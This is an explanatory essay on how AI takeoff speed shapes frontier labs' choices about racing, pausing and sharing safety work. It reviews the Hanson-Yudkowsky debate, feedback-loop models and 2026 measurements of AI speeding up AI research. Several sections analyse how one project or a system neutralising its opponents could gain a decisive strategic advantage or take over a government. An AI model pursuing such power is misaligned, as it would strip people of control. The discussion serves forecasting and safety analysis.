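# How beliefs about AI takeoff speed change which safety strategies make sense for AI labs

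## What do takeoff speed and lab strategy mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. A fast takeoff takes days to months. A gradual takeoff, which older texts usually call "slow", takes years and has large visible effects before it ends. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, and guesses at its length range from minutes to decades or more.

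Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each has to decide how hard to push for more capability and how much effort to put into alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend and checking that it does. Mistakes in alignment do little harm while systems are weak and people can correct them. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to break its own rules. Today a developer who discovers a jailbreak can patch it in the next version, and this approach could keep working in a gradual takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the developer might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready.

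### Length, jumps, timing and participation

How long takeoff lasts depends on how its start and end are defined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures from when a machine matches a representative human adult to when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Under Davidson's definition, takeoff begins well before any machine matches a person at everything.

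Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she takes the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past 20 years. She then supposes that AI takes over all their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into one calendar year. On the fast view, physical technology hardly improves for some months while AI systems improve their own software, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the gradual view, AI still improves AI, but the feedback loop also requires machines to do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who are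 unworried about AI expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science would speed research up modestly or merely keep it from slowing.

A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend, and a takeoff can be fast without one. For example, a hypothetical system whose ability doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as capable after a year without ever departing from its trend. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. A discontinuity can also happen without a fast takeoff, if a breakthrough produces a sudden jump and progress then returns to its old pace for a decade. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the base rate of large technological jumps low, then reviews reasons why AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with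 roughly human-level ability across the board) might be an exception. Because takeoff can be fast without a jump, a low base rate for jumps is only weak evidence about how short takeoff could be.

Timelines are forecasts of when takeoff will begin. Bostrom stressed that someone can expect human-level machines to be very far off and still expect progress from there to superintelligence to be very quick. Forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed do tend to be correlated, though people disagree about the direction. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that, all else being equal, a slower takeoff implies an earlier start, while Cotra thinks people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later start. Both can be right. If two forecasters agree on when superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a longer takeoff must expect it to begin sooner. But if they disagree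 about how hard AI progress is in general, the one who thinks it is harder will expect both a later start and a longer takeoff.

Bostrom also asked how large a fraction of the world economy would go through takeoff together. A few weeks of very rapid growth could happen in many places at once if every lab had access to the same improving systems, and several years of growth could take place inside one secret programme. But a short takeoff makes it more likely that the leader goes through it alone, because a rival six months behind would not have time to catch up if takeoff lasted a week.

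### The debate up to 2018

Much of the disagreement goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their posts. Yudkowsky based his case on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

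Kaj Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* explains self-improving AI by comparing it to a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, total earnings grow linearly (y = mt). If the investor reinvests it, the growth rate is proportional to the sum already there (dy/dt = my), so the total grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that people had never been able to rewrite their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own design and use the better design to make the next improvement. He did not think this guaranteed an explosion, because a program that speeds up other programs makes only one round of gains when run on itself. He expected self-improving AI either to stall like this or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between that people would experience as steady progress.

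Hanson answered that economies are full of such loops, in which dozens of factors speed one another up. Diminishing returns hold them back, and the usual result is ordinary exponential growth, with rare shifts to a faster rate. He also read Yudkowsky as predicting that a single AI would go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would hold equally well if foom took two years. Hanson said that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might then have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but not unheard of. They were now arguing less about speed than about whether the growth would stay inside one project. A two-year takeoff would be gradual, but if it stayed secret, outsiders would get none of the warning that makes a gradual takeoff easier to manage.

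Bostrom's book, six years later, sorted takeoffs into three classes by what people could do during them. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people can use only what they prepared beforehand. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which gives governments time to use their existing institutions but not to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. Bostrom's "slow" takeoff is much longer than what most later writers mean by a gradual one.

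To reason about which class to expect, Bostrom proposed a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's expression, the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom called the expression qualitative because the terms have no agreed units, but it shows where feedback enters. At what he named the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. The length of takeoff then depends on whether research gets harder faster than the system gets better at it. Suppose that optimization power grows in proportion to I after the crossover. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = kI and growth is exponential. If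 recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, because the easy improvements come first, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to I, dI/dt = kI² and I goes to infinity at a finite date, which in practice means that growth accelerates until it reaches some physical limit.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, would be low around the human level, partly because a project could buy much more hardware and its system could quickly read what people have written. He concluded that a slow takeoff was improbable. Participants in an online reading group, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, replied that a lab would already have used the hardware and the text to get to human level, which seems right. Language models support this for text at least, since labs trained them on much of the public internet long before they matched human experts.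 The guide to the same session also shows how far an ordinary firm is from crossover, the point at which a system drives most of its own improvement. If Google made web search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the firm would save 0.05% of its staff's working time and make its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast.

In a 2014 Overcoming Bias review of the book, Hanson still objected to the idea that a single project could take over the world. He argued that the project would have to improve software faster than everyone else combined, and that most of the feedback that helped it would also help its rivals. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and imagining that one blacksmith would create it alone.

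The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, as Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, Christiano's figure for growth before takeoff, output takes more than 23 years to double.

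The test rests on the argument that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that this one will have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky disputed the second step in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), a transcript of an exchange with Christiano. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano's essay had anticipated the example, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will select for it at every stage. The chimpanzee case shows that similar designs can have very unequal effects, but it is weaker evidence about companies that try to sell each intermediate version.

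### Why a "slow" takeoff can bring large effects sooner

Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2040. The one who expects a fast takeoff pictures 2038 as a fairly ordinary year. The other expects a gradual takeoff and thinks that by 2038 AI will already do much of the world's work and the economy will be growing faster than ever. A "slow" takeoff therefore has larger effects earlier. Christiano drew the strategic lesson that, in a slow takeoff, people will have to handle the most dangerous systems in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

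Yudkowsky objected that the date of superintelligence is not fixed. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the large effects may also come later, measured from the present. The objection is fair, and it limits Christiano's claim to the effects coming sooner relative to superintelligence. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than one with a jump, which is a good reason to drop the word "slow".

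The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different problem with using gross domestic product as the measure. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, is what matters for safety, and it could come years before output accelerates. Faster growth depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and countries, which requires cheap systems, new factories and beating established competitors. Seizing political power might take only one very expensive system. He compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

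The test can also fail in the other direction, by counting a takeoff as slow when it gave people almost no warning. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. It would be too expensive to raise output much, so the economy could later double in four years before it doubled in one. He would rather judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how alarmed people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how much else is changing. These are harder to score than output, which anyone can look up. But a lab that waited for output to accelerate could easily have made its important decisions already.

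### Racing, pausing and sharing

A lab that races prioritizes reaching the next level of capability over most other aims, to gain or keep a lead. The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leading lab's current capability. Racing puts pressure on a lab to limit how much speed or performance it gives up to make its system safer. A lab may race for non-commercial reasons, such as wanting to build the first very powerful system itself because it thinks its rivals are careless.

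Pausing means stopping or delaying capability work. In a unilateral pause, one lab pauses without agreement from others. In a joint pause, several labs stop together, and each needs some way to tell whether the others have stopped. Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of capability growth without halting it. A pause can build up an overhang of unused computing power or known methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once work resumes. A pause may therefore delay takeoff but also make it shorter.

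Sharing safety research means giving rivals methods for aligning, testing or monitoring AI systems. This can make a rival's system safer while requiring little from the rival. But some of these methods also make a system more useful, so sharing them helps the rival catch up. Labs can combine the strategies, for instance by racing on capability while publishing their safety work.

### What the choice depends on

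The choice among these strategies depends on how long takeoff lasts, how big the leading lab's lead is, how much time safety work takes, how valuable that time is, and what the loser of a race keeps.

Suppose a lab has a six-month lead and needs four months of safety work before it can responsibly begin takeoff (these numbers are invented too). The work leaves it two months ahead. If takeoff lasts one month, the lab finishes before its rival starts. In a five-year takeoff, the two labs go through nearly all of it at the same time, and the four months make little difference to either. If the lab's lead were only three months, the same safety work would put the rival ahead, which would matter far more in a one-month takeoff than in a five-year one.

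The value of time for safety research also depends on when that time comes. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so a lab might reasonably give up some time now to have more during takeoff. One reason to believe this is that researchers will by then have systems close to the dangerous ones, which they can study and use to help with their research.

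The lab that wins the race might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all its rivals. The losers would then keep only what the winner allowed. If several firms instead continue to share customers and profits, second place is still worth having, and a lab has less reason to cut safety work to finish first.

A fast takeoff makes winning the race more valuable but also makes hurrying more dangerous. Cotra argues for racing on the grounds that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country that gets there first could probably impose its will on everyone else. She also sees the same speed as a reason to slow down, because people would want a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200. A gradual takeoff weakens both arguments. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*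 finds that a gradual takeoff is more likely to end well on the whole but is not unambiguously safer, since weaker AI would bring great economic and social change before the most dangerous systems arrived. A lab that wins with a misaligned system does not get the benefits of winning, so even in a fast takeoff, whether racing makes sense also depends on how likely the lab's own system is to be safe when it wins.

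## How fast might takeoff be, on present evidence?

Bostrom's ratio divides the research effort going into an AI system by the difficulty of improving it further. Later forecasters restated the ratio in quantities that a lab can measure, at least in principle, and some measurements appeared in 2026.

### The feedback loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Let R be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that has gone into improving the software so far. The model assumes that

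A = R^r

so each doubling of R multiplies A by 2^r. The exponent r shows how well research still pays. At r = 1.5, doubling all past effort makes the software about 2.8 times as good. At r = 0.7 it makes it only about 1.6 times as good.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research per month on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A:

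dR/dt = kA

The first equation implies that A's growth rate is r times R's growth rate. R grows at the rate kA/R, and R equals A^(1/r), which gives

growth rate of A = rkA^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate keeps rising as the software improves, without limit in the model. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but its growth rate keeps falling. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to a hypothetical case in which the first doubling takes six months.

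| r | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.2 years |

Even at r = 1.5, the thousandfold improvement takes more than two years if the first doubling takes six months, and the first three doublings account for over 14 months of that. If the first doubling took one month instead, all ten would take less than five months. So a fast takeoff requires a short first doubling as well as r above 1. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a human-level researcher from superintelligence.

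*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing a given performance needs) by the growth rate of research inputs. This follows from the first equation. The post answers the objection that such estimates are too high for an explosion driven by software alone. Many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network at a time, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Labs have been enlarging their training runs, which inflates the measured gains. In a software-only explosion, the chips would stay roughly fixed and the gains would be smaller.

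Davidson shows how a lab could correct for this, again with made-up numbers. Suppose a lab trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. The lab should instead train a model with its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times. Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small. But even a small bias can matter if r is close to 1. If the lab's research inputs had tripled over the same year (also an invented number), the correction would lower r from 1.1 to 0.8, changing the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson asks labs to publish the figures that would settle this. Until they do, outsiders who estimate r have to guess how labs measure their own progress.

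### Whether computing power breaks the loop

The equations above leave out experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and automated researchers cannot quickly increase the supply. Suppose labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each. With the chips fixed, software that is twice as good then raises research output by a factor of only 1.4, and the threshold for accelerating growth moves from r = 1 to r = 2. In the worked example with r = 1.5, the second doubling would take 6.7 months instead of 4.8, and growth would slow. A stronger objection is that research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions, in which case extra labour would add nothing once all the chips were in use.

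The usual reply is that better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If software that is twice as good halves the computing power each experiment needs, the number of experiments doubles along with the labour, and the threshold goes back to 1. This reply holds for experiments that a lab can run at small scale, but it fails for methods like the one in Davidson's example, which look barely worth keeping until a lab tests them in a large run.

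### What AI contributes to research now

According to internal figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI.

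Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, applied standard economic models to the code figure and estimated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the poll result would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls an effect of that size very unlikely.

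AI tools can also increase people's speed more than the value of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the difference may come from tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April to one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

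Tests of research ability avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

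Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a much worse result when it asked agents for a new invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to devise a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both this test and Anthropic's trial gave agents a score to improve, so the lack of a clear target cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that Epoch wanted a general method, whereas Anthropic's agents only had to do well on a single problem. Epoch has used only one invention so far, so this is weak evidence either way.

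Judgment may be the scarcer ability. To test it, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments at which people had chosen badly, so the figures show that models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than researchers in general.

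In November, METR published its wider update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on Epoch's own work tasks, even though two of them lead its index of general capability.

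### How much faster progress has become

None of these results shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

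METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The score covers well-specified tasks, on which AI does best, and Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence it found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

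Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and the computing half has not sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas having become harder to find, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of very roughly tenfold. This is consistent with the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, though the earlier doubts about such reports apply here too.

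The same arithmetic limits the speed-up if people keep setting research directions. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. Suppose it is 5%, and AI does everything else instantly. A researcher who spent the whole day setting directions would then get 20 times as much done as before, and could not exceed that without handing over some of the decisions. On Cotra's assumptions, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, a 20-fold speed-up in labour makes algorithms improve about 4.5 times as fast and overall progress a little under three times as fast. That would be remarkably fast, but the pace would hold steady rather than keep accelerating. For takeoff to be explosive, AI would also have to choose what to work on, which is what it did worst at in the tests.

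Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at models from July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

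### A jump or a steeper trend?

The acceleration could be a steeper trend, which might continue, or a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, looked like a jump. Judging by Anthropic's chart, the company's index rose by about eight points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken about six months at the earlier rate of roughly 15.5 points a year. Anthropic's estimate of the new rate depended heavily on where it started the new trend line. The new slope was 1.86 times the old one if the line started at Opus 4.5, but more than four times if it started at Opus 4.6, the next release.

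Two facts from that spring count against self-improvement as the cause of the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Even taken at face value, the jump put Anthropic only about four months ahead of its earlier path, which is a small discontinuity at most.

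The models that followed are harder to explain by a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as a step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but points out that the unreleased models in METR's data do not fit that account. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data well. There are too few models to tell whether this or METR's simpler line is right, and extending the two lines gives different dates.

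A steeper trend could also have causes other than automated research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous author, notes in a comment on METR's findings that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, the comment adds, because they were not yet good enough. It suggests that Anthropic may have gotten the same one-off benefit a year later, when its progress sped up similarly in late 2025. METR's findings are consistent with this explanation. The acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably helped to start Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

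OpenAI's data point the other way. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Labs can measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins, so using it to train reasoning models cannot directly explain the change, though larger training runs might. Reasoning training could also have started Anthropic's acceleration, and automated research could have kept it going. This is close to METR's view, but METR could not publish some details, including its reasons for crediting AI with 80% of the current speed-up.

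METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows less sign of acceleration than people often assume. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Anthropic says that time horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every four. Its own examples are four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Growth therefore slowed from about four and a half doublings in the first year to three in the second. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests why growth looks so fast in the first year. It re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both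 are tenfold increases. Much of the first year's apparent progress fell within that two-to-30-minute range. Three examples cannot establish a trend in either direction, but they show that a change in doubling time is weak evidence of a change in the underlying pace.

Overall, the evidence favours a steeper trend with a modest jump partway through. AI very probably caused some of the steepening, but it is less certain how much, or whether the trend will keep getting steeper, as a self-reinforcing loop would require.

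### How long takeoff could last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, maintains a model that simulates how automation speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's result to mean that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without automation. The result surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November 2026 below 4%.

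They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down, meaning roughly the point when a company would rather have its automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. When they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027. Adding their estimate that the speed-up was 1.2 times in May makes the date later, because it implies slower growth than the simulation typically produces. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

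These are mostly forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, but they also bear on how long takeoff would last. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. They expect the automated researcher during 2027, so they must think there is a substantial chance that AI will go from that milestone to surpassing top experts within months. They also report that a simple model of Davidson's reaches superintelligence in about a year if software alone can sustain an explosion. Cotra's plain extrapolation gives less than a year if the acceleration compounds. Both results depend on r staying above its threshold, which the measurements so far do not test, because a lab can double its pace once at almost any value of r.

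Several possible limits could make takeoff longer. If r is below 1, or if experiments need more chips than better algorithms can save, progress will eventually depend on building more chips and power stations. If judgment stays hard to automate, progress will be limited by how fast people work. Anthropic also describes a possible future where the trend stalls because scaling stops producing gains or because energy and chips run short, though it considers this unlikely and says that none of the trends it measures has slowed yet. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes an immediate stall less likely but is little evidence about later years. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

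One to three years is a reasonable central guess for the length of takeoff, but the evidence doesn't let a lab rule out six months, or a decade or more. Nothing measured in 2026 points to a takeoff of days. Even the fastest forecasts here have takeoff lasting most of a year, and a lab has to train and test each generation of models on chips it already has. A takeoff of many decades looks harder to defend than it did before METR's assessment, since the present acceleration would have to fade soon.

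The same sequence of events can fall into different categories depending on when takeoff is said to start. Suppose automated research began to speed up progress noticeably in early 2026, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, and superintelligence follows at the end of that year. If takeoff starts with the superhuman AI researcher, it lasts six months and is fast. Under a definition like Davidson's, takeoff starts when AI could readily do a fifth of cognitive work, so it could already be under way and would last about two years.

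## How large an advantage does a lead give?

How big an advantage a lead gives depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every d months, and a rival follows the same path L months behind, then

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/d)

The table applies this to invented leads and doubling times.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
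|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.41 times | 4 times | 64 times |

If capability is measured as useful work per chip and doubles every year, a rival three months behind could match the leader by running 19% more chips. If it doubles every month, the rival would need eight times as many chips as the leader.

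### When growth accelerates

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Suppose instead that the leader's first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the rival stays exactly three months behind. These numbers are also invented. The leader's advantage then grows even though its lead stays at three months.

| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
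|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |
| 23.6 | 64 | 7.1 | 9 times |

The leader's advantage shrinks when growth slows. If the leader reaches a limit that better software cannot get past, the rival reaches it three months later and the gap closes. So even a ninefold advantage might last only a few months, and the leader would have to do something lasting with it in that time.

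### One front-runner or many?

Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the usual length of a lead. For six weapons and space technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union developed, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, he found that the second country was between about one month and five years behind the first. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage, whereas several projects will go through takeoff at the same time if it lasts decades.

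Overlapping takeoffs can still produce a single winner. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Each system takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. This result depends on most of the growth coming late. If progress were even, the rival would be halfway to superintelligence when the leader got there.

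Hanson expects many comparable projects. He describes intelligence as an average over many separate abilities, each dependent on its own software modules. A much better general system would need better versions of thousands of modules, which he thinks is more innovation than one project can produce. A project that keeps its inventions to itself also gives up the income from selling them. Modern AI has weakened the argument about modules, because a single training run can improve a language model at thousands of tasks. The argument about income has held up better, since frontier labs sell access to their models and need the money to train new ones.

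In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could pull ahead even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During the industrial era, he thought, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over.

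He replied to Hanson that the leader can have more ideas to work with than any rival while making only a small share of all discoveries, because every project can use published ideas but only the leader can use the ones it keeps secret. He did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

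Kokotajlo later decided that this argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. To use invented numbers, suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 a month. The leader is then three months ahead. If public progress raises the rival's pace to 1,000 a month, the same 300 ideas put the leader only nine days ahead.

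Kokotajlo compares the labs to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This describes labs that keep all their ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. How well a lead lasts therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Automated research may make this more likely, because a lab whose own AI does most of its research depends less on what others publish.

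Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. He argued that a company that refused to sell its technology would have less money for computing power than its competitors, and that in a fast-growing economy its investors would soon be poor compared with other investors. Kokotajlo replied that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project. He also thought that a company could take control of a government through lobbying and activism without fighting it.

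### From capability to power

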